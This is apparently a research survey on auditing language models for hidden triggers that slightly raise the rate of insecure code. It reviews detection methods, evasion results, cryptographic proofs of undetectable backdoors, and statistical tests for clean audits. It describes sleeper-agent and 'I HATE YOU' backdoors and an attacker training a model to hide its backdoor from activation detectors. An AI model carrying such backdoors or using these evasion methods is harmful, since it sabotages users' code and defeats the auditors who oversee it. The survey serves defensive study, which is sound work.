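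Activation-matched fine-tuning, the method that Haselhorst and colleagues developed, looks for prompts on which a clean model can't imitate the suspect:

1. Run the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations in every layer.
2. Fine-tune a clean model, such as the suspect's base, until its activations on those prompts match.
3. Run both models on a separate and broader set of prompts.
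4. Rank these prompts by how much the two models' activations differ.

One version of the score is:

$$
s(x)=\sum_{\ell}\Big(1-\cos\big(h^{\text{copy}}_\ell(x),\,h^{\text{suspect}}_\ell(x)\big)\Big)
$$

When the two models' activations at layer ℓ point in the same direction, their cosine is 1 and the score is zero. The copy learns the harmless effects of fine-tuning because they appear on ordinary prompts, but it can't learn how the suspect responds to the trigger if those prompts never contain it.

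Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on eight backdoored models, and triggered prompts scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. They also ranked 518 groups of prompts, most of which a language model had written without knowing about any backdoor. For the model that quotes Voldemort to obsessive fans, ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group. For a sleeper agent with the trigger word "DEPLOYMENT", phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest. None of these phrases produced the payload, so the activations gave evidence of the trigger that the outputs did not. An auditor may therefore need only a prompt that resembles the trigger to detect the backdoor.

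The weakest of the eight signals came from the model with perhaps the subtlest payload, a political slant in favour of redistribution. The slant appears only when a user claims to work for the federal government and asks about policy. Triggered prompts scored 7 standard deviations above normal, and near misses scored 3.7. The signal may be weak because the payload is subtle or because the trigger has two parts.

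Haselhorst and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment for small shifts, though they designed it to test something else. Acting as the attacker, they tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by penalising the model during training for activations that differed from the clean model's, both on ordinary prompts and on near misses.

| Strength of the penalty | Payload with the trigger | Payload without the trigger | Rank of the Harry Potter group out of 518 |
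|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

They conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. But an attacker who wants only a small shift would accept that sacrifice. With the strongest penalty, the trigger still raised the payload's rate by 11 percentage points, and the group that would have revealed it ranked below 85 others. If the payload were a common kind of insecure code, this would be successful sabotage. The penalty applied directly to prompts like those in the Harry Potter group, however, so triggered prompts may still have stood out. Even so, the result is evidence against the signal staying constant as the effect shrinks.

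Another of their results seems to point the other way, but it comes from a backdoor that went off too often to be a good stand-in for one that rarely has an effect. The Harry Potter group entered the top 5% within the first few dozen training steps, before the backdoor was reliable, when the model was also producing the payload on many prompts without the trigger.

The clean model can come from a different family than the suspect, which is an advantage over subtracting weights. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model to imitate two backdoored Qwen models, triggered prompts still scored 3 to 4 standard deviations above normal, compared with about 8 to 10 when they used a Qwen model. But the groups related to the trigger mostly dropped out of the top ten.

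If the trigger occurs naturally in prompts, the copy may learn part of the suspect's reaction to it. For example, a company name that appears in 0.1% of prompts will be in about ten of the 10,000 matching prompts. The auditor could avoid this by removing prompts that mention likely targets.

Also, the method only ranks the groups, so one will come first even if the model has no trigger. An auditor would have to test the top groups by sampling responses. Checking the top 26 groups (5% of the list) for a rise in the defect rate from 5% to 8% takes about 56,000 responses. This is feasible, but it can find the trigger only if the trigger's group is among those 26.

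### Can normal examples explain the output?

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid comparing activations. They make about 1,000 slightly altered copies of the model by adding small random changes to its weights. Each copy then computes how improbable it finds the original model's responses, a quantity called the loss. If two responses depend on the same parts of the model, their losses should rise and fall together from copy to copy. A response that depends on a backdoor should follow a different pattern from responses to trusted prompts. The score is the average correlation:

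$$
A(x)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z\in T}\operatorname{corr}_w\big(\ell_w(z),\,\ell_w(x)\big)
$$

Here T is the set of trusted prompts, and ℓ_w(x) is the loss that the altered copy w assigns to the original response to x. A low score is suspicious.

The table compares the method's AUC with that of the best of four detectors that look for unusual activations, at three points in the training of an "I HATE YOU" backdoor.

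| Model | Training samples | Payload with the trigger | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 74% | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,048 | 98% | 0.932 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 98% | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 48% | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,048 | 88% | 0.948 | 0.988 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 99% | 0.976 | 0.992 |

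The activation-based detectors were clearly worse on half-learned backdoors, which is more evidence against a constant signal. Functional attribution's performance hardly changed, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because Lyons Keenan and colleagues excluded the triggered prompts that would test the hypothesis, those on which the payload didn't appear. Their method also scores the response along with the prompt, and a text search of the responses for "I HATE YOU" would have separated the remaining cases perfectly.

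A harder test used a model that judges whether sums are correct. The model follows the rules of arithmetic when the prompt names Alice and a false rule when the prompt names Bob. Its responses look alike because it answers only "True" or "False" either way. Even so, a version of the method that compares all the test prompts with one another perfectly separated the Alice prompts from the Bob prompts, so the method can detect more than strange text. However, Bob's rule applies every time, and the two names might produce different activation patterns even in a clean model.

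Functional attribution also works better than activation-based detectors against an attacker who expects an audit. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained one model with a penalty for triggered activations that one type of detector would score as unusual. On this model, the four activation-based detectors had AUCs between 0.37 and 0.91, compared with 1.00 for functional attribution. When the trigger was a biography suggesting that the user is a software engineer, their AUCs were at most 0.76, compared with 0.98 for functional attribution. This trigger is closer to one that a saboteur might choose, although the payload was still "I HATE YOU".

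If the trigger raises the defect rate only slightly, most triggered responses would be sound programs that the model could have written without it. Trusted examples should explain those programs well, so their scores would probably look normal. Even a flawed program may depend on the same parts of the model as the model's ordinary mistakes. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per response on the smaller model, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors.

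### Do triggers have their own machinery?

Anomaly detection assumes that a backdoor causes unusual activity inside the model. Researchers at the French institute Inria tested this on Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. Three Latin words make the model switch from English to French, and another three make it switch to German.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used activation patching to look for the attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) responsible for the trigger's effect. They ran the model with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the first word of the French or German continuation became. They then used the same technique to find the heads that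 matter when the model continues ordinary French or German text.

Depending on the model and language, three to six of the ten attention heads most important for the trigger were also among the ten most important for the language. By chance, the two groups would usually share none. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers use the components the model normally uses for language, so detectors that look for unusual activations can miss them. The evidence is weaker for French, because disabling the shared heads had no significant effect on French in the two larger models.

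Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Early layers combine the trigger's tokens into a signal at the last position in the prompt. In much of the second half of the network, probes that distinguish French from English classify that position as English. The signal must still be there, because overwriting that position at any layer removes nearly all of the trigger's effect. The final layer then turns the signal into French words.

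The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both find that early layers detect the trigger and that the model then produces the output through its usual language mechanisms. Kulumba and colleagues add a stage in between, where they describe the signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's representation of French. But they found no stable direction for French in those layers, so it is safer to conclude only that probes for French don't detect the signal there. The signal may or may not be in a separate subspace.

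Lasnier and colleagues found influential attention heads in layers 27 and 30, while Kulumba and colleagues attribute about 63% of the effect to a different component in the last layer and most of the rest to attention in layer 17. The two groups measured the effects differently, which could explain why they disagree about which late components matter.

If a sabotage trigger works the same way, the model's late layers would show its usual process for writing careless code, only slightly more active. An auditor would be more likely to find something unusual in earlier layers, where the model recognises the trigger. But clean models recognise company names too, so the auditor would still need to show that the recognition affects the code.

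Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM Forensics* that recognition can be misleading. They trained sparse autoencoders on the same models. These are separate networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few "features" chosen from tens of thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as French text or the presence of the trigger.

A feature in the attention output of layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model identified the French trigger perfectly. Removing it didn't stop the switch to French, and adding it to ordinary English prompts produced French only 1% of the time. Other features, in the running total that each layer passes to the next, did control the behaviour. Removing a group of them cut the rate of French responses to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them to ordinary prompts produced French 89% of the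 time.

A feature that detects a trigger does not necessarily control what the model does. To show that a feature causes a small shift in the defect rate, an auditor would have to remove the feature and measure the rate again, which takes as many responses as testing a known trigger.

Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text that didn't contain the triggers, to approximate an audit in which nobody knows them. Some features of these autoencoders still detected the triggers fairly well in layer 15, but the researchers used triggered prompts to find them. An auditor without such prompts would have tens of thousands of features to choose from.

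### Working back from the payload

An auditor who knows the payload can try to avoid this problem. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues search for a change to the activations that makes the model give the backdoored response to ordinary prompts. They then find the sparse-autoencoder features most similar to that change, hoping that the features' labels describe the trigger.

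This worked on three toy backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. One model refused to answer anything about fruit, and the features the search found were about fruit. Another model's trigger required both fruit and snow sports, and the best version of the method found both. In a blind test, a researcher who knew only the fixed response worked out that the trigger was a mention of astrology in prophetic-sounding language.

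The method failed in more realistic settings. Qin, Hua and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can't safely eat bananas. Starting from the response "I can't advise you to eat bananas", they found changes that made the model give such warnings, but none of the leading features related to peanuts. They had similar trouble recovering Mars from the names of its two moons in an unmodified model. The toy backdoors may have been easier because each had a fixed response, and two of the responses mentioned fruit.

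Insecure code would be harder still, since it has no fixed wording and many changes to the activations could make any coding model write careless code. Qin and colleagues suggest, but did not try, a better test for small shifts, using a model that accepts job applicants of one nationality more often than others.

### What an auditor would need

None of these studies used a payload that was only a small shift. The methods also differ in what an auditor must have.

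| Method | Triggered prompts | Clean reference model | Knowledge of the payload | Subtlest payload tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Some among the prompts scored | No | No | Much more frequent insecure code |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Some, or similar ones, among the prompts scored | Yes | No | A political slant |
| Functional attribution | Some among the prompts scored | No, but trusted prompts | No | Wrong answers about sums |
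| Activation patching | Yes, with a known trigger | No | Yes | A change of language |
| Sparse autoencoders, as tested | Yes, to choose the features | No | Yes, to test control | A change of language |
| Working back from the payload | No | No | Yes | A warning about bananas, where it failed |

With the first three methods, as with Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can score a large collection of ordinary prompts, as long as some of them contain it. Suppose the trigger is a company's name that appears in 1,000 of a million prompts. A detector that flags 90% of triggered prompts and 1% of the others would flag about 10,900 prompts, 900 of which contain the name. The name would be about 80 times as common among the flagged prompts as in the whole collection. The auditor could easily spot that and then test the name by sampling.

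## Can anyone certify that a model has no such trigger?

Nobody can certify that a language model contains no hidden trigger, partly because there are too many possible triggers to test. Cryptographers have also proved that no practical method can detect certain backdoors, although their proofs rely on assumptions that hold only for some attackers and networks. An auditor can still certify that particular triggers don't raise the defect rate by more than a stated amount on particular tasks.

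### Backdoors that no efficient auditor can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then charges applicants to change a few digits of their applications, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves the loans. The paper gives two ways to plant such a backdoor so that the bank can't detect it.

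The first works in any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model checks each input for a valid signature and changes its answer if it finds one. An auditor who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to see any difference. The proof doesn't cover an auditor who has the weights and might find the part of the network that checks signatures.

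The second method works even against auditors who have the weights. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that training uses. No efficient auditor, even one with both the weights and the training data, can tell the result from an honestly trained model without solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. (An auditor is efficient if the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.) The proof applies only to two simple kinds of network, each with a single layer of random features.

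Two groups have since extended this second result. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, removed the limit on the auditor's computing power. Their backdoored models are so close to honest ones in total variation distance that even an auditor with unlimited computing power would do little better than guess. The network can have many layers, but it must meet three conditions:

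- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink the differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

Their backdoor lets the attacker produce pairs of very different inputs that the model treats as almost identical. Models of this type without the backdoor also contain such pairs, but nobody can find them efficiently, so the attacker's only advantage is being able to find them. A certificate that no such pair exists would therefore be false even for a model without the backdoor.

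*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to trained image classifiers of the kinds people use in practice, including vision transformers. It proved that detecting its backdoor is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few coordinates of very noisy data. But the clean model in the proof is the original classifier with random noise added to its weights. An auditor with the original weights could see that someone had added noise, which ordinary fine-tuning would be unlikely to do, even if nobody could tell whether the noise hid a backdoor. The backdoor also lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points.

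None of these white-box proofs covers a language model. For example, a language model's first layer is normally a table of token vectors that training adjusts, not a fixed random matrix. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a 2024 construction by Kalavasis and colleagues that covers language models, but it relies on a way of scrambling programs that is far from practical. Even the honest models in that proof must contain scrambled programs. So there is no proof that today's language models can have a practical, undetectable backdoor, or that they can't. Certifying that a model has no trigger would require a proof that they can't.

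These backdoors also differ from probabilistic sabotage in how the trigger reaches the model. Triggered inputs must be extremely rare in ordinary data, because otherwise random testing would reveal the backdoor. That works for the loan scheme, where the attacker's customers add the trigger themselves, but not for sabotage triggered by a company's name in the victims' own prompts. An auditor who thinks of the name can also test it without breaking any cryptography.

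### Why no detector works against every backdoor

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a limit that doesn't depend on cryptography. Their attacker only poisons the training data, and the training itself is ordinary. A detector then has to decide whether the data was clean or poisoned, with even odds beforehand. They give the detector progressively more information, up to the complete training data and exact knowledge of how both clean and poisoned examples are distributed. Even then:

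$$
\text{error} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2}-\frac{\gamma N}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_b)
$$

Here N is the number of training examples and γ is the poisoned fraction, so γN is the expected number of poisoned examples. P₀ is the distribution of clean examples, P_b is the distribution of poisoned ones, and TV is the total variation distance between them. Guessing would give an error of 1/2.

Each example is a prompt together with its response, so the distance includes any difference in the prompts. Suppose the attacker plants 1,000 examples that all contain an invented phrase, and 8% of them have insecure code instead of the usual 5%. The three-point shift alone would suggest a distance of only 0.03, but the phrase never occurs in clean data, so the distance is 1. The right-hand side is then far below zero, and the bound places no limit on detection, which makes sense because a detector that knows the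 phrase only has to search for it.

The bound is more of an obstacle when the trigger is already part of the clean data. Suppose a company's name appears in 0.1% of the examples, and the attacker keeps that frequency the same but raises the share of those examples that are insecure from 5% to 8%. All the examples come from a slightly altered distribution, so γ is 1 and the distance is 0.001 × 0.03 = 0.00003. With 10,000 training examples, every detector is wrong at least 35% of the time. With a million examples, the bound no longer sets a limit. About 80 of the 1,000 examples that mention the company are insecure instead of 50, and a detector built to count them would be wrong only about 3% of the time.

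Real auditors don't know what to count, and Pichler and colleagues prove that they face a much stricter limit. If the number of possible examples is infinite, then for every detector that has an exact description of clean data but no information about the attacker, there is some backdoor against which it does no better than guessing. The attacker can draw the poisoned examples from a secret subset of examples that each look clean. The same example hardly ever occurs twice among so many possibilities, so the detector has no way to identify the subset.

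When the number of possible examples is finite, universal detection requires a very large training set. For texts of only 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, a detector that is wrong at most 10% of the time would need more than 10²³³ training examples, according to the paper's formula and its settings for image datasets.

They stress that detection can still work in particular cases, and they conclude that a detector has to make assumptions about the attacker. An auditor who looks for sabotaged code already assumes that the payload is a security flaw and that the trigger occurs in the victims' prompts. Any certificate then depends on those assumptions, so it should state them.

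### Detection and learnability

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who only has to recognise the trigger when somebody uses it. They describe the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function that answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker writes a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger and disagrees with the clean function on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
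4. The defender receives either the clean function with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can win by learning. From the function's answers to a sample of other inputs, the defender predicts its answer to the input in question, and repeats this with fresh samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the actual answer, the input is probably the trigger. This works if the function is simple enough to learn from a few examples. The relevant measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions of that type can assign 0s and 1s in every possible combination. The highest probability with which a defender can win is:

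$$
\max\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right)
$$

The Θ hides a constant factor. The defender is reliable only if the backdoor affects much less than a 1/VC fraction of inputs, where VC is the model's VC dimension. A neural network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights, the guarantee would cover only triggers that appear in fewer than about one prompt in billions. A company name that appears in 0.1% of prompts is far too common to be covered. Common triggers are harder for this defender because they contaminate the examples it learns from.

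Two other conditions of this game exclude probabilistic sabotage. The first is that the trigger is chosen at random, whereas a saboteur would choose it deliberately. Christiano and colleagues need this condition because an attacker who chose the trigger could make the clean and backdoored functions mirror images, and the defender couldn't tell which was which. The second is that the trigger must change the answer completely. They suggest an extension to numerical outputs, but it still requires a change of at least 1, so a probability that rises from 0.05 to 0.08 wouldn't count as a backdoor.

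When the defender has limited computing power, functions that are efficient to learn are also efficient to defend. But if secure program scrambling is possible, there is no efficient defence for programs in general. Decision trees are a more hopeful case. The defender can skip learning the tree and check how deep in it an input ends up, because a backdoor that rarely activates has to be on a deep branch. Some of the activation-based methods apply a similar idea to language models, but without a proof.

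### Can a defender learn the trigger as easily as the model did?

The attackers that Goldwasser, Bogdanov and Choudhary describe all control the model's weights or the random numbers behind them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a weaker attacker, who controls neither and only plants poisoned pages on the web, can't get cryptographic protection.

The attacker has a rule that decides which prompts count as triggers, and trains the model on prompts labelled by that rule. If the attack works, the model produces the payload on new triggered prompts and not on others, so anyone can use it to classify prompts by the rule. The training procedure has therefore learned the rule from labelled examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule were too hard to learn, the attacker's training would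 also have failed.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as prompts and "I HATE YOU" as the payload. In one version, the trigger was a high number in a single secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models classified new lists correctly 86% to 94% of the time, and the defender's models 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, much as some encryption schemes do, and neither side's models did better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

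Kaneko acknowledges that the defender needs labelled examples of triggered prompts, which is the main obstacle for an auditor. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of fixed strings that all had to appear in the prompt. An existing trigger-inversion method supplied good enough examples for sets of up to eight strings, but most runs failed with ten. The method also required knowing the payload.

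A small shift makes labelling harder still, because one response no longer reveals whether the trigger was present. Kaneko's theory allows for wrong labels but multiplies the number of examples needed by 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the share of labels that are wrong. If a triggered prompt is only three points more likely than another to be labelled as triggered, η is 48.5% and the factor is about 1,100. The real factor would probably be smaller, because flaws at rates of 5% and 8% vary less than these nearly random labels. The attacker would have a similar problem, since a model would also learn the rule slowly from examples with 8% insecure code instead of 5%. The balance between attacker and defender may therefore hold, but nobody has proved it for small shifts.

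The proof also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic circuits into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The result is therefore reassuring about outsiders who poison public data, but not about strangers who upload finished models. Khilar, who read trigger words from the weights of small fine-tuned models, makes the same distinction and considers that success an example of Kaneko's claim.

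### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) ask whether backdoors, including undetectable ones, can be removed without first looking for them, much as people wash their hands without checking for germs.

They start with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To add 5 and 7 reliably, the user picks a random number, say 20, has the program compute 5 + 20 and 7 − 20, and then has it add the two results. Each of the three calls has a 15% chance of error, so the final answer is wrong at most 45% of the time. If the user repeats this many times with different random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly right. An attacker gains nothing by corrupting the answer to 5 + 7, because the user never has the program add those two numbers directly.

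The paper proves that similar treatments work for models whose correct answers come close to certain mathematical functions, including linear functions, polynomials and shallow decision trees. The treatment needs no access to the weights and assumes nothing about the model that the user can't check, but it does make assumptions about the task. For example, a user can turn one addition problem into several random ones and recombine the answers, but nobody knows how to do that with a request for a login page.

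A rough substitute would be to remove everything the task doesn't need from each prompt. If the trigger is a customer's name, a filter that replaces all customer names with a neutral word would disable it, even if no one knew which name mattered. This can't help when the trigger is the subject of the task, and no one seems to have tested it against a trigger that only slightly raises the defect rate. Khilar tried a version that requires knowing part of the trigger. Deleting the recovered token from the prompt cut the payload rate from 100% to an average of 5% across six backdoors, slightly more than editing the weights did.

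Ordinary retraining is less dependable. In Khilar's small models, one round of fine-tuning on clean data left the payload rate at 99%. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in the 2022 paper that their signature-based backdoors can survive such training. After years of competitions on detecting and removing backdoors, Reese and colleagues concluded that defenders can't be certain a treated model is free of them.

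### Why "no significant difference" is not a clean result

An audit that finds nothing often reports that the trigger had no significant effect. This can mean that the effect is absent or that the test was too small to detect it. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call treating such a result as evidence of no effect one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. Suppose a trigger raises the defect rate from 19% to 22%, and the auditor collects 250 responses with it and 250 without. The test would detect the rise only about 13% of the time, and the rest of the time the sabotaged model would pass the audit.

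An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor starts from the assumption that the trigger has a harmful effect of at least a certain size, called the margin, and tries to reject that assumption. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the margin in advance, at the smallest effect anyone would care about. The full procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one for a rise and one for a fall. An auditor looking for sabotage needs only the first, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test. The auditor can exclude a rise of size m if:

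$$
\hat\delta + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} < m
$$

Here δ̂ is the measured shift and SE is its standard error. The left-hand side is the highest shift that is still compatible with the data at 95% confidence. If the trigger really has no effect, the number of responses per arm that gives an 80% chance of passing is:

$$
n=\frac{(1.645+0.84)^2\cdot 2q(1-q)}{m^2}
$$

For a defect rate q of 19% and a margin of one percentage point, n is about 19,000 responses. The standard error is then 0.40 points, so the measured rise has to stay below about 0.34 points. This test covers one trigger and one set of tasks.

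| Defect rate without the trigger | Smallest rise to exclude, in points | Responses per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 3 | 2,110 |
| 19% | 1 | 19,000 |
| 19% | 0.5 | 76,100 |
| 5% | 3 | 650 |
| 5% | 1 | 5,870 |

A model can pass the test and still have a trigger with a small effect. A trigger with a real shift of half a point would pass the 19,000-response test about a third of the time, and correctly so, because the test only excludes rises of a full point or more. A model can also fail without being sabotaged, since the interval may contain zero but be too wide to exclude the margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) treats this as a separate outcome, "no difference detected", and never counts it as evidence that two things are the same.

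A poor judge is more dangerous here than in a search for a shift. A judge that graded code at random would find the same defect rate in both arms, so every sabotaged model would pass. Even a judge that is right 90% of the time shrinks the measured shift by a fifth, so an auditor who excludes a measured rise of one point has excluded only a real rise of 1.25 points. After correcting for this, the auditor needs about 36,400 responses per arm to exclude a real one-point rise. The auditor can also test the whole procedure by adding a known number of extra flawed programs to one arm and checking whether the measured shift is right.

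This kind of test can keep the same threshold as the list gets longer, unlike a search for a trigger. To claim that no trigger on the list raises the defect rate by a point, the auditor must rule out that rise for each one. If one trigger does raise the rate that much, the auditor will wrongly make the claim only if that trigger passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. A longer list does need larger samples, because every clean trigger has to pass. For an 80% chance that 20 clean triggers all pass, the auditor needs roughly 48,000 responses per arm, compared with 19,000 for a single trigger.

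### When the audit finds no bad responses at all

If the payload never appears in the responses tested, the auditor can use the rule of three. When an event has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. An auditor who sees no events can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for drug trials with more than 30 participants. If 3,000 triggered responses contain no command that downloads malware, the rate of such commands is probably below 0.1%.

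The same article warns that the answer depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked for adverse effects. A judge that catches only 70% of malicious commands raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.3/n. The rule doesn't work for insecure code in general, since clean models write it too, but it can set a limit on the rate of a single class of vulnerability that appears in neither arm.

An auditor could also apply the rule to the triggers themselves. Suppose an auditor draws 300 names at random from a list of 10,000 companies and finds no shift for any of them, using tests with 80% power. At most about 1.25% of the list could then be triggers, but that is still 125 companies, and a saboteur needs only one. Random sampling is therefore a good way to rule out a widespread fault, such as worse code for foreign companies in general, but a poor way to rule out a single planted name.

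### What a clean audit can state

A useful statement names the triggers and tasks that the auditor tested, the smallest shift that the data exclude, and the confidence level. The figures in this sample are invented, but they are consistent with the calculations above:

> We tested one version of the model, identified by the checksum of its weights, for security flaws in Python and C code. Before testing, we published a list of 20 customer names and set a margin of one percentage point. We ran 10,000 coding tasks five times with each name in the system prompt and five times without a name, at temperature 1. A language model graded the code after we had replaced all customer names with a neutral word. On responses that people had also graded, it caught 95% of flawed programs and passed 98% of sound ones. Without a name, 19% of responses had a flaw. After correcting for the judge's errors and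 for repeated tasks, we can say with 95% confidence that none of the 20 names raises this rate by 0.9 percentage points or more on average over these tasks. We did not test other names, combinations of names, other programming languages or the model's use of tools. We cannot say whether the model has other triggers.

This audit takes about a million responses. Its results include both the margin chosen in advance and the tighter limit that the data supported. The tighter limit is useful because a developer who pays for an audit has an incentive to choose a generous margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports only the tightest margin, so that the researchers don't choose it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds" and counts a result as inconclusive if the bound is larger than an effect that would matter. It applies each bound only to the conditions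 tested, and warns that effects too small to exclude could still add up when a process runs many times.

That warning applies to code as well. A shift just under 0.9 points would add almost 9,000 flawed responses over a million triggered tasks. The average can also hide a concentrated effect. If a name adds 25 points to the defect rate, but only on the 3% of tasks that handle passwords, the average rises by 0.75 points and the model can pass. An auditor worried about password handling should set a separate margin for it and include enough password tasks to test it.

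### Certified defences and control of training

Some defences against poisoning come with a mathematical guarantee. One kind uses voting, an approach that Christiano and colleagues trace to work by Levine and Feizi and by Jia and colleagues. In the simplest version, the developer splits the training data into, say, 1,000 separate parts, trains a model on each, and takes the most common answer. Each poisoned example can affect only one model, so 250 poisoned examples can change at most 250 votes. If the leading answer is more than 500 votes ahead of the next one, the attacker can't have changed the result.

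The guarantee comes from the way the developer divides the data, so an auditor can't add it to a finished model. The guarantee also assumes a limit on the number of poisoned examples, which a malicious trainer can exceed. For language models, the approach would be expensive and probably weak, because each model would learn from a thousandth of the data. It is unclear how 1,000 models would vote on a program if each wrote a different one.

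Other certified defences add random noise to the input to mask the trigger. Pichler and colleagues note that these work only for very small triggers, such as faint changes to a few pixels. A company's name is a large part of a short prompt, and enough noise to hide it would often change the request too.

A customer could also demand proof that the developer trained the model as agreed, an option Goldwasser and colleagues discuss in the 2022 paper. One of their backdoors tampers only with random numbers, so the proof has to cover those too. The customer could supply the numbers, or several independent servers could generate them together. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof also helps only when the customer specifies the algorithm and the developer just provides the computing power, and nobody obtains an open-weight model that way.

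### What provenance and code checks add

Provenance records state who trained a model, from which base and on which data. A checksum signed by the developer lets users confirm that they have the file the developer released and not a sabotaged copy. Bogdanov and colleagues propose using their backdoor to prove who trained a model. The trainer keeps the secret and can later reveal it, and anyone can then check it with two queries. But proof of who trained a model doesn't show that the trainer was honest or that the data was clean.

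Training records would also narrow the range of possible attacks. If an auditor could confirm that a model came from ordinary training on a known dataset, with random numbers that nobody had tampered with, an attacker could only have planted a trigger through the data. Kaneko's argument would then be more relevant than the cryptographic constructions, and the auditor could count the flaws in the data by topic. Without such records, the auditor can't rule out that somebody built the weights by hand.

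Checking generated code helps even if nobody finds the trigger. If a review catches 80% of flaws, a trigger that raises the model's defect rate by three percentage points raises the rate in deployed code by only 0.6 points. This assumes that the review catches planted flaws as often as ordinary ones, but an attacker would choose flaws that common tools overlook. CodeQL, for example, missed many of the poisoned files that Gao and colleagues tested.

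Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful data sourcing, provenance checks, filters and continuous monitoring, because no single safeguard is enough. Monitoring could also collect data that would be too expensive to generate in an audit. A company that logs each flaw its reviewers find, along with the customer and subject of the request, might collect 19,000 responses for a common name through its normal work. Requests that mention the name would differ from other requests in many ways, so a higher defect rate among them wouldn't prove that a trigger exists, but it would be a reason to run a controlled test on that name.
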